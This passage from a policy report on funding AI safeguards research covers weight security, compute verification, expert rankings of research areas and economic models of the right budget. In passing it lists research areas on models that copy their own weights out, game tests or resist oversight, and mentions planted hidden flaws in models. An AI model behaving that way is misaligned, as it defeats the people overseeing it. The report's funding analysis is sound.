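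- **Software:** audit the code that AI companies depend on, replace insecure parts, and extend mathematical verification to frontier AI systems.
- **Hardware:** develop chips and clusters that resist tampering, and trace where their components come from.
- **Personnel:** screen people with sensitive access, and protect them from blackmail and recruitment by foreign agents.
- **Facilities:** study whether a level 5 data centre is feasible, build small prototypes, and then build full-scale ones.
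- **Operations:** have government hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes with the access of an employee, and share intelligence about threats.

IFP gives no total cost. Its only figure is "tens of billions" for the full-scale data centres, which the government would own and run with private partners. Even $20 billion would be more than 130 times the higher estimate, given earlier, of what the United States, Britain and Canada together spend on safeguards research in a year. It would be about 2.5% of Anthropic's computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. Most of the money for the data centres would buy buildings and chips that would do useful work anyway, so counting it as safeguards research would be misleading. A budget needs an estimate of the extra cost of making a data centre secure, which the feasibility study might provide.

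The plan sensibly puts the cheap steps first. The prototypes would be large enough to run finished models but not to train new ones. Engineers could use them to learn which defences slow the work most, and the government could move a dangerous model into one in an emergency. If the prototypes showed that level 5 was impractical, the government would avoid the largest expense.

There is only poor evidence about how well current systems would withstand an attack. IFP judges that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. This expert judgement is hard to check because successful spies leave few traces and companies rarely publish their weaknesses. The agents that reached OpenAI's stored secrets in July 2026 are one sign that it may be right. The incident also suggests that RAND's budgets could soon overstate what an attacker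 needs, because one with capable AI agents may need far fewer than a thousand people.

Companies already have good reason to stop ordinary thieves, so public money should go mainly to levels 4 and 5. IFP points out that a foreign state could plant a hidden flaw in a model and leave it unused until a war, without hurting the company's profits in the meantime. Governments also have anti-tampering technology and knowledge of foreign intelligence services that companies cannot buy. Sharing some of this might help more than a grant, though it would risk leaks.

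### Compute verification

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas or lines of code. Compute verification uses this fact to check claims about AI development. If two governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would want to hand over its models. Most proposals for pacing AI development would need some form of verification like this.

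Sales records show who bought the chips and how many. Inspectors can compare them with what they find in a data centre, and with its electricity use, which is hard to hide. A cloud provider, which rents out chips, also knows who is paying, how many chips they use, for how long and how those chips are connected. From these facts it can estimate the size of a job without reading any of the customer's data. For example, a chip might perform at most 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. If a customer uses 10,000 such chips for 90 days, the total is:

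10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

That is about three times the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A provider could report the customer on this basis alone. But a customer who split the job equally among four providers would stay below the threshold at each, so the providers would have to share their records to detect this. A state with its own data centres could avoid these providers.

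Chips could give more detailed evidence. In a method called attestation, a chip produces a signed statement of which program it is running. An outsider can check the statement, and the chip's owner should not be able to forge it. IFP includes attestation in the hardware research it wants NSF and DARPA to fund. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a related scheme for training runs. Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a full training record. Inspectors could then choose a few segments of the run, repeat them, and check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

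Inspectors could check a training run with less computing by repeating randomly chosen segments. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 segments and lied about 20 of them, inspectors who repeated 100 at random would catch at least one lie about 88% of the time, using about a tenth of the original computing. Small rounding differences accumulate, so large clusters rarely give exactly the same result twice, and inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept. They would also have to know about every chip, since the method can't detect training on undeclared chips.

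Even perfect records of the calculations that chips performed would not reliably distinguish safeguards research from capability research, because the two often use the same calculations.

| Safeguards research | Capability research | What the chips do in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model to respect limits on its authority | Train a model to write better programs | Produce answers, score them, adjust the weights |
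| Test whether a model can break into a network | Test whether a new model is better at long tasks | Run the model as an agent in a simulated environment |
| Look for signs of deception inside a model | Look for parts to remove so that the model runs more cheaply | Run the model on many texts and store its internal numbers |

An agreement that limited capability research but exempted safeguards research would therefore be hard to enforce from chip records. Developers would have a reason to label as much work as possible "safety", and reasonable people could disagree about some of the labels. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026 depended on the company's own classification. An outside inspector could try to repeat the estimate by reading the code, the training data and the researchers' plans, but these are what a company or a state would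 most want to keep secret.

Even training a model and serving customers are getting harder to tell apart. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding the successful attempts. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which resembles ordinary use. A limit on all computing, or on the number of chips in one place, would avoid some of these problems, but it would also restrict harmless work and become less effective as researchers learned to get more from each chip. One compromise would allow a fixed amount of computing for safeguards research in a facility where inspectors from both sides could examine the work.

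Compute verification has been tested less in practice than weight security or misuse safeguards, and most schemes are still designs or small demonstrations. Companies have almost no commercial reason to do more testing, so public money would probably make a large difference. A government could begin with a cluster of a few hundred chips, pay one team to evade verification and another to detect the evasion, and publish how often the second team succeeded. Engineers from a rival country could take part, since both sides will have to trust the same equipment.

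Work on the chips should start early because a new feature takes years to design and manufacture. Once ready, it could spread fairly quickly. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, half would have it after one year and three quarters after two. Verifiers would still need another way to account for the older chips, such as inspections or sealed buildings.

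## How can research areas be ranked for funding?

Experts have published several lists of priorities for safeguards research since 2025. The lists differ a good deal, mainly because the experts asked different questions, so a funder has to choose criteria before relying on any of them.

### What to measure

The obvious criterion is how much severe harm a solution would prevent if researchers found it and developers used it. On its own, this favours grand problems that nobody knows how to solve, so a funder also has to ask how much progress extra money would buy. Neglect by other funders matters too, because a grant achieves little if it pays for work that a company was about to do anyway. A rough formula combines the three:

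value of a grant = harm a full solution would prevent × share of the solution the grant buys × share of that work nobody else would fund

Suppose a solution would prevent an expected $50 billion of harm, and a $10 million grant brings it 1% closer. That progress is worth $500 million. If companies would have done 80% of the work anyway, the grant adds only $100 million in value.

The results also have to arrive before the danger does. If the work takes six years and the funder sees a 40% chance that the danger comes sooner, the value falls to $60 million. Nobody knows when the danger will come, so an area is more attractive if it would be useful under several forecasts. A plan for responding to AI incidents helps whether progress is fast or slow, whereas a method for supervising systems far beyond human ability helps only if such systems are built and the method is ready before they are.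 A funder may also want to place a lower value on research that helps developers build more capable models.

### A survey of 53 experts

The most detailed attempt to apply the first two criteria comes from IAPS. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, mostly authors of papers they had chosen as examples of work in each area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents picked the fields they knew and rated areas within them, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), by their agreement with two statements:

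- **Importance:** resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

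O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
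| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Practical work on measuring and monitoring ranked highest. Three areas on groups of interacting agents also ranked in the top 11, while the mathematical theory of why neural networks learn ranked near the bottom. The researchers were optimistic overall, with 52 of the 53 rating at least one area 4 or higher on both questions.

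The survey also supports some distinctions within fields. Checking whether interpretability methods are valid ranked 13th, while finding features and circuits inside models ranked 60th. This is consistent with the case for paying independent researchers to test interpretability tools.

O'Brien and colleagues singled out eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Most of them involve security engineering.

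| Area | What it involves | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | Limiting who and what can reach a model's weights | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply chain integrity | Checking that nobody has tampered with hardware or software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Mechanistic understanding of reasoning | Working out how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing self-exfiltration | Stopping a model from copying its own weights elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
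| Weight security and key management | Encrypting stored weights and guarding the keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing | Keeping weights secret even while chips are using them | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | Finding deliberate sabotage | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Getting a model to report what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |

"Not tractable" is too strong a description of these scores. A 3 means that respondents were neutral, and only two of the eight areas scored below that. Understanding how models reason is even among the survey's 15 most promising areas, although O'Brien and colleagues say they required a tractability score of at least 4 for that list. Experts seem to have been unsure what $10 million would achieve. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for the security work.

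### How the order changes

Three areas from the survey show how much a ranking depends on the criterion. The importance scores and the $10 million tractability scores below are real, but the rest are guesses for illustration.

We assume that nobody else would fund 60% of the extra work on weapons tests, since several government institutes and non-profits already run them. The share is 40% for monitoring agents, because companies that sell agents have a reason to pay for it, and 80% for access control, because companies guard against ordinary thieves more than against foreign states. We also assume that $300 million over five years would raise tractability to 4.5 for weapons tests, 4.4 for monitoring agents and 4.25 for access control.

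| Method | Weapons tests | Monitoring agents | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance only | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.75 |
| Importance × tractability with $10 million | 20.2 | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| The same × share nobody else would fund | 12.1 | 7.9 | 10.5 |
| The same with $300 million | 12.6 | 8.2 | 16.2 |

Access control ranks narrowly first on importance but falls to last when the funder also considers tractability. It moves ahead of agent monitoring when the funder adds how neglected each area is, and returns to first with the larger budget. A donor with $10 million and a government with $300 million could therefore agree on all the facts and still be right to fund different areas.

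The neglect factor should cover only what others would do with the next round of money. The survey asked what an *additional* $10 million would do, so respondents may already have allowed for existing funding. If they did, counting it again would penalise well-funded areas twice.

### How far to trust the scores

The most obvious weakness is that some areas had few raters. Only three people rated the importance of weapons tests, and only three rated their tractability. If one person had given one point less on each question, the area would have fallen from 2nd place to 14th. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, leaving 76 in the ranking. They advise readers to treat the results as directional. The area in 6th place, finding dangerous abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, has much firmer support because sixteen people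 rated it and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area.

A better survey, with 30 experts in each of the 20 broad fields, would cost only about $20,000, plus the cost of finding the experts. Answering for one field in the existing survey took about ten minutes, so the experts would need 100 hours in total, at $200 an hour. Their average ratings would be much more precise than those from a few people. In a later exercise on AI security priorities, experts' ratings of a typical project had a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the same kind of scale. At that level, the standard error of an average is about 0.5 with three people and about 0.16 with 30.

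Adding more raters would not remove experts' bias towards their own fields. People who have spent years on a problem tend to think it important, or they would have left. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to spread this bias evenly by asking everyone about their own field, but researchers in some fields are more critical of their own area than researchers in others. The seven people who rated the importance of finding features and circuits disagreed sharply, which lowered the average. A small field whose remaining members are all enthusiasts would score higher, even if most outsiders thought it hopeless. A funder could test for this bias by asking people in neighbouring fields to rate the same areas.

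Multiplying the averages also assumes more than the scale can support. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with a statement, and moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" need not represent the same gain as moving from "neutral" to "agree". The importance question covers only reducing the risk of harm above a threshold, so an area that might prevent an accident with 200 deaths and one that might prevent a pandemic could both get a 5. The highest promise score is less than five times the lowest, but the real difference in value could be a hundredfold or more.

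*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the exercise mentioned above, addressed this problem by converting the ratings 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in its scoring guide. The conversion can reverse the ranking of two areas. If four people give one area a 4, its ordinary average is 4 and its converted average is 10. If two people give another area a 5 and two give it a 2, its ordinary average is 3.5 but its converted average is 50. The new scale favors areas that some experts consider exceptional, so the ranking's accuracy depends heavily on whether those experts are right.

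### A ranking by cost-effectiveness

Gekker and colleagues, most of them from RAND and the AI security company Irregular, also tried to include cost and neglect. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of 68 projects, seven others estimated the effort each would take, and researchers counted existing efforts. The formula was:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

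Dividing by cost changes the ranking. An online collection of security guides and tools ranked first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, although it scored only 8.75 out of 100 for importance. Confidential computing had the fourth-highest importance score, 42.73, but its cost-effectiveness of 0.02 was the lowest of the 20 projects in the published table. A funder who strictly followed the cost-effectiveness ranking would fund the online collection first and might never fund confidential computing to protect model weights.

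The formula also seems to treat neglect wrongly for large engineering problems. It divides a project's value equally among all the efforts, so if nine teams are already working on a problem, a tenth gets credit for a tenth of the benefit. This is reasonable when any one team could solve the problem alone. But if the nine are too small to succeed, a large new programme might provide most of the value. The count of existing efforts also leaves out secret work by companies and governments.

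One project, developing ways to audit the security of AI companies and systems, did well on both measures and is a good candidate for early funding. One reservation is that three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and simulated attacks to AI companies and governments. Gekker and colleagues disclose this affiliation, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that it had influenced the results.

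*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence: A Delphi Study of 272 International Experts* (2026), a much larger study, ranks the risks themselves but does not assess how well anyone could reduce them. It can inform estimates of harm averted but not of progress per dollar. The experts disagreed more about risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical record for calibrating estimates. A larger sample therefore helps less with the risks that safeguards research mostly addresses.

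### The Singapore Consensus and AI Forge

Researchers can also set priorities by meeting to agree on a text. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It sorted the research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, but did not rank the topics. A text that everyone can comment on is unlikely to leave out anyone's field, so it is more useful for surveying the research than for deciding how to divide funding.

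The new edition is more selective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out in July after a second meeting, names three critical priorities:

- preventing misuse and making society more resilient to it;
- safety methods for open-weight models, which it estimates to be 3 to 12 months behind the frontier;
- tests, alignment and control methods that still work when a model recognises a test or resists oversight.

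It also adds societal resilience as a fourth branch of research, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba and Huawei. They identified "areas of mutual interest", where rivals can share results without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk and some methods of verification. A security funder could reasonably favour such work, since a safeguard protects more people if foreign developers use it too.

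The new edition also points out that progress sometimes depends more on using existing solutions than on new research. For sexual abuse images, the science is comparatively mature, and the main gaps are in common standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. The contributors think that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A ranking that scores only research problems will miss cases where the next dollar should go to putting existing solutions into use.

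DARPA chose AI Forge's challenges mainly because companies neglect them. The table compares them with the other lists.

| Area | 2025 survey, rank out of 76 | AI Forge | 2026 Singapore Consensus | 2026 security workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing and restraining agents | 4th | Three of nine challenges in the second cycle | Critical priority | Agent permissions 3rd for importance |
| Tests for biological and chemical weapons | 2nd | None | A priority for biological and chemical security | Outside its scope |
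| Tests that models cannot game | 3rd and 6th | One challenge in the first cycle | Critical priority | In neither top ten |
| Safeguards for open-weight models | 62nd and 67th for the nearest areas | No separate challenge | Critical priority | In neither top ten |
| Keeping weights secret while in use | 23rd | None | Not one of the three critical priorities | 4th for importance, last of 20 for cost-effectiveness |

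Overseeing agents is the only one of these subjects that features prominently in all four lists. This agreement is encouraging, but the lists are not fully independent. For example, Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research contributed to the first Singapore Consensus and co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, and O'Brien and colleagues thank him for his help. People who read the same papers and attend the same workshops can also make the same mistakes. And once every list recommends an area, other funders will probably move into it, so an additional dollar may achieve more elsewhere.

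Some of the disagreement is due to timing. O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 ranking left out tests of AI systems that automate AI research because too few people rated the area. By late 2026, according to GovSignals, controlling autonomous research had its own challenge in AI Forge's second cycle, and the new Singapore Consensus calls for ways to measure how much AI research is already automated. A funder who relied only on the 2025 ranking would have missed this area.

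### Why a portfolio is better

Funders have good reason to spread money across research areas that would succeed in different circumstances, because the scores used to rank areas are inaccurate, each area can absorb only so much money, and the future is hard to predict. A single ranked list instead encourages them to start at the top and continue until the money runs out.

Suppose a government can spend its budget on tests or on secure hardware, and thinks dangerous AI systems are equally likely to arrive soon or late. Spending everything on tests yields 60 units of benefit if the systems arrive soon and 20 if they arrive late, an average of 40. Secure hardware takes years to build, so spending everything on it yields nothing if they arrive soon and 90 units if they arrive late, an average of 45. Ranking by average benefit puts hardware first, even though it has an even chance of achieving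 nothing.

Suppose the government divides the money equally, and half the money produces 70% of the benefit in each area because it funds the best projects first. The benefit is 42 if dangerous systems arrive soon and 77 if they arrive late, an average of 59.5, which is better than either choice alone. If half the money produced only half the benefit, the average would be 42.5, slightly worse than hardware alone. A government might still accept that lower average to avoid being left with nothing in a crisis.

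A month after the survey, one of its co-authors moved in this direction in a memo to the US government, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025). The memo recommends three groups of research: understanding and testing new capabilities, securing hardware and infrastructure, and preparing for a world with many agents. The second group would have placed low in a ranking based strictly on promise. The memo also recommends that the White House science office and the National Science Foundation publish an annual survey of progress and priorities.

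A government's portfolio could have four parts. The largest number of grants, though not necessarily the most money, would go to tests and agent monitoring, where $10 million can produce results within two years. Security against foreign states and compute verification would get fewer, larger commitments lasting about five years, because a half-finished secure data centre offers no protection. The third part would be small grants in areas where experts disagree strongly. Building AI systems with mathematical guarantees ranked only 45th in the survey, but its 12 raters disagreed more than those of any other area, and a few million dollars might show which of them were right. Britain is already funding this work. The last part would be a reserve for problems that nobody has listed yet. Survey respondents suggested 16 directions that were missing from the original list of 105.

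Scores are most useful for comparing projects within each of these parts, because those projects have similar costs and timescales. The split between the parts depends on forecasts and on how much risk the government will accept, which no survey of researchers can settle. The government can adjust the quick grants each year as evidence comes in, but it should keep the hardware budget steady, because engineers who lose their funding after 18 months leave little usable work.

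A small funder does not need to cover all four parts, because what matters is the combined portfolio of all funders. A funder with $10 million should look at what others already cover and fill the largest gap. Similarly, AI Forge's lack of a challenge on protecting model weights is a fault only if no other agency funds that work.

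## How large a budget can be justified?

Rankings help a government divide a safeguards budget, but not decide how big it should be. Published figures range from a few hundred million dollars a year for one line of research to most of what humanity consumes. They differ so much largely because their authors asked different questions.

### What must be true for a programme to pay for itself

In break-even analysis, an analyst starts with the cost of a programme and works out what it would have to achieve to be worth the money. Nobody has to agree on how likely a disaster is before starting. The programme breaks even when:

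cost = fall in the probability of a loss × size of the loss

A $10 billion research programme to prevent a $1 trillion loss breaks even on average if it lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point, for example from 5% to 4%. If it lowers the chance only from 5% to 4.5%, the expected savings cover half its cost.

A trillion-dollar loss is less remote than it sounds. The economist Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that US agencies routinely value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million each, 100,000 deaths count as a $1 trillion loss even if nothing else is damaged.

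The required fall changes in proportion to the cost and in inverse proportion to the loss:

| Size of the loss | $1 billion programme | $10 billion programme | $100 billion programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 point | 10 points | 100 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 points | 1 point | 10 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 1 point |

These are percentage points, so the reduction cannot be larger than the original risk. Good research might remove a fifth of a 5% risk, which would lower it by one point. If the risk is only 0.5%, research can lower it by at most half a point, so the $10 billion programme cannot pay for itself by preventing a $1 trillion loss.

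Discounting and side benefits often matter. If the disaster would come in ten years and the government discounts future losses by 3% a year, a $1 trillion loss is equivalent to about $744 billion today, and the required fall increases to 1.3 points. If the research also lets hospitals and the armed forces use AI sooner, and that is worth $4 billion, only $6 billion remains to be recovered, and the required fall without discounting drops to 0.6 points.

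In March 2026, RAND published a break-even analysis of a major national investment in AI trustworthiness research. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), it aimed to find out whether the investment could be justified across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Varying the assumptions together is sensible because a programme that is justified under most combinations does not depend on any single forecast.

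A programme might also pay for itself by preventing many smaller losses. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a normal part of life. In earlier work at RAND, Jackson and David Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to sketch plausible AI incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. If a typical incident cost $500 million, a $10 billion programme would have to prevent 20 of them to break even. A funder could count such incidents, and so would have some chance of finding out whether the research was working.

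Jackson argues that a country's resilience will depend less on how developers build AI models than on how people use them and how well society recovers from failures. This is also a reason to question research budgets. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a $1 trillion loss. Research that reduces the chance to 4% is worth $10 billion, and so is emergency planning that reduces the loss to $800 billion. If the planning costs $2 billion and the research costs $10 billion, the government should start with the planning.

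The estimate of the loss is probably the easier of the two inputs to improve. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could give a government better loss estimates, but they have no special knowledge of how much a grant for interpretability would reduce the probability of a loss.

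### Jones's model of the best budget

Breaking even is a weak test, because a programme can pass it and still be too large. Jones tried to find the best level of spending on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and a single risk of extinction arrives at the end of the period. The person should keep moving money into safety until the next dollar would do more good as consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a short formula:

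safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million divided by average US consumption of $56,000 a year is about 180. Jones suggests 0.01 as a plausible lower bound for effectiveness and 1% as a reasonable figure for the risk over two decades. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

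The calculation excludes people who are not yet born. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes in general. A government can reach this conclusion without accepting longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously.

In the fuller model, extra spending becomes less effective as the total grows. Jones's central case assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Research can remove at most half of that risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if research can remove only a fifth of the risk. Giving some weight to one future generation, as large as today's population, raises the budget to 29.5%.

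Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs gave a budget of at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year. A third of the runs gave zero, either because the risk was very small or because research could do little about it.

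To make such sums seem less strange, Jones compares them with the nearly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year fails a simple break-even test. Over ten years it would cost each American about $134,000, using Jones's figure of $85,000 for annual GDP per person, and would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost.

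The likely explanation is that the model weighs the benefits of ten years of spending against only one year of lost consumption. Counting the loss in all ten years has the same effect in Jones's equations as dividing the risk by ten. Justifying the 15.8% budget would then require an initial risk of 10%, and with a risk of 1% the best budget would be zero. The short formula has the same problem. Its 1.8% is right for a single year of spending, but if the spending has to continue for ten years to have its effect, the figure becomes 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion.

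Even $56 billion is several hundred times what the United States, Britain and Canada together appear to spend each year, so Jones's broad claim that governments spend too little could still be right. But that figure is based on an assumed effectiveness of 0.01, which nobody has measured.

The same values give a more useful test for a modest programme. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $10 billion programme would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by three in a million. In Jones's central case, the first $10 billion would reduce it by only about one in a million. A programme three times as effective would break even. The first projects in a neglected field should be among the best, so I would not treat this result as evidence against a modest budget.

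### How much people would pay to remove the risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what share of consumption people would give up, every year and forever, to be certain that advanced AI was safe. ("p(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable.) They assume that this AI does all economically valuable work better than people, takes over the most important decisions, and makes the economy grow by between 5% and 40% a year.

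Growiec and Prettner calculate that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, if the economy grows by 30% a year and people discount the future by 3% a year. They also consider much lower risks, with a 1% chance that the AI has the wrong goals from the start and a 1% chance that an AI with good goals goes wrong and causes extinction 50 years later. People would still give up at least 10% of consumption a year in every combination of growth and discounting they tabulate.

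The paper overstates this result by presenting it as the answer even for someone as unworried as Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher whose estimate of p(doom) is below 0.01%. The two 1% chances apply only after an AI takeover has happened, and together they make a risk of about 2%. In the paper's illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance of happening, which reduces the total risk to 0.01%. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, someone with this view would pay roughly 0.1% of consumption instead of 25%.

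Fast growth also makes the sacrifice smaller than it sounds. When consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up a quarter of it sets people back about one year. Many would accept that to avoid a 2% chance of extinction.

The larger problem is that Growiec and Prettner put a price on removing the risk completely and do not model what research would achieve. A patient who would pay $50,000 for a cure might pay nothing to a clinic that can't provide one. Their result is better read as an upper limit on what safety is worth. When they assume greater risk aversion, which they consider more realistic, people either prefer not to build the AI or would give up almost everything to make it safe. That supports caution about building such systems more directly than it supports any particular research budget.

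### A third of AI research budgets

Funders could avoid these calculations by setting aside a fixed share of their AI spending. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The one-third figure is a norm that they did not derive from an estimate of the risk or of what the money would buy.

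A norm like this is easy to understand, and the safety budget grows automatically with capability research. For Anthropic, a third of research and development spending in the first half of 2026 would have been about $3.2 billion, more than five times the earlier rough estimate of $580 million. For the US government, a third of the $5 billion it pledged in July for AI in science would be about $1.7 billion.

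But a company could meet the target by relabelling ordinary product work as safety. A government with a small AI research budget would also owe very little, although its citizens might be in as much danger as anyone else's. And if a company's budget rose from $10 billion to $100 billion, its safety budget would have to grow tenfold whether or not anyone had ten times as many good ideas.

### From willingness to pay to a budget

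A high willingness to pay justifies a budget only if the money reduces the risk. Suppose a research programme has a 30% chance of finding a method that would halve a 4% risk of a $1 trillion loss. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that companies would use the method and a 60% chance that it would be ready in time. If these chances are independent, the programme has a 9% chance of success, and the expected fall in the risk is 0.18 percentage points, worth $1.8 billion. A $1 billion programme would be worth its cost, but a $10 billion programme would not. If companies were certain to ignore the method, the programme would have no expected benefit, and even $1 million would be too much to spend on it.

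Past research gives limited help with these estimates. Economists have studied the social returns to research since Zvi Griliches began publishing on them in the 1950s. Yet in a June 2026 research agenda, the Federation of American Scientists describes the field as unable to answer basic questions about what research spending produces, for whom and how soon. Safeguards research is even harder to assess because its main benefit is that a disaster does not happen.

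The field also has to be able to use the money. At $300,000 per researcher, 1% of US GDP, or $310 billion a year, would pay for more than a million researchers. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. There are surely many more now, but nowhere near a million. A government that tried to spend that much would mostly raise salaries, buy chips and fund weak projects.

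The last part of a budget may achieve much less than the first, even if the budget as a whole is worth more than it costs. Suppose a $10 billion programme cuts the probability of a $1 trillion loss by 1.5 percentage points. That reduction is worth $15 billion, so the programme passes the break-even test. But if the best $4 billion of projects account for 1.2 of those points, the other $6 billion buys a reduction worth only $3 billion. The government should spend $4 billion, for a net gain of $8 billion instead of $5 billion.

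I think about $1 billion a year is a defensible first target for the United States. Over ten years it would cost $10 billion, and it would break even if it cut the probability of a $1 trillion loss by one percentage point. If half the money went on people and half on computing and equipment, it would support about 1,700 researchers, a number the field could plausibly reach in a few years. The target is about seven times what the United States, Britain and Canada now seem to spend together, so the budget would have to rise in steps. Congress could raise it faster if good proposals were going unfunded, or hold it down if reviewers had trouble finding enough good proposals. Secure data centres would need a separate budget.

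In a proposal of similar scale, the New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that federal agencies invest $1.5 billion over five years in neuro-symbolic AI for uses where failures are dangerous. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, which could make their behaviour easier to guarantee. At $300 million a year, the proposal would take almost a third of a $1 billion budget, which seems too much for one approach when experts disagree about which will work.

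### Where the money could come from

The simplest source of funding is the ordinary federal budget. A billion dollars is small by federal standards, but Congress would have to approve it every year. The New Lines Institute suggests that an existing federal working group should coordinate the $1.5 billion it proposes, which might prevent duplication but would not provide new money.

Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips most widely used for AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. Neither Jones's paper nor Gilson's article gives a rate. If buyers spent $200 billion a year on taxable chips and the tax did not reduce sales, a rate of 0.5% would raise $1 billion. On the same assumptions, raising 1% of US GDP would take a rate of about 155%, but a tax that high would reduce sales.

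A chip tax would have some advantages. The companies that buy the most chips are generally the ones building the most capable models, so those who create the risk would pay for much of the research. Few firms make the chips, so the tax would be fairly easy to collect. Revenue would also grow with the industry without annual changes to the rate.

The tax would fall on harmless work too, including weather forecasting, medical research and safeguards research. Universities could get a rebate. The law would have to cover every kind of AI chip, because several large companies design their own and would otherwise escape the tax. Companies might move data centres abroad to avoid a high rate, though at 0.5% few would do so.

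Its effect on safety is less obvious. The model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager implies that, when developers are identical, raising the price of computing improves safety if more capable systems are much harder to make safe, and reduces it if they are not. At 0.5% either effect would be tiny. A rate high enough to slow AI development would be a form of pacing, and the government would have to defend it as such.

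If governments agreed to slow AI development, companies would probably buy fewer chips, and the tax on chip sales would raise less just when researchers had more time to use the money. Congress could deal with this by paying the revenue into a fund and spending a steady amount from it each year. A fund that collected $2 billion a year for three years and spent $1 billion a year would have $3 billion left, enough for another three years if chip sales stopped.

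## Which ways of spending public research money work?

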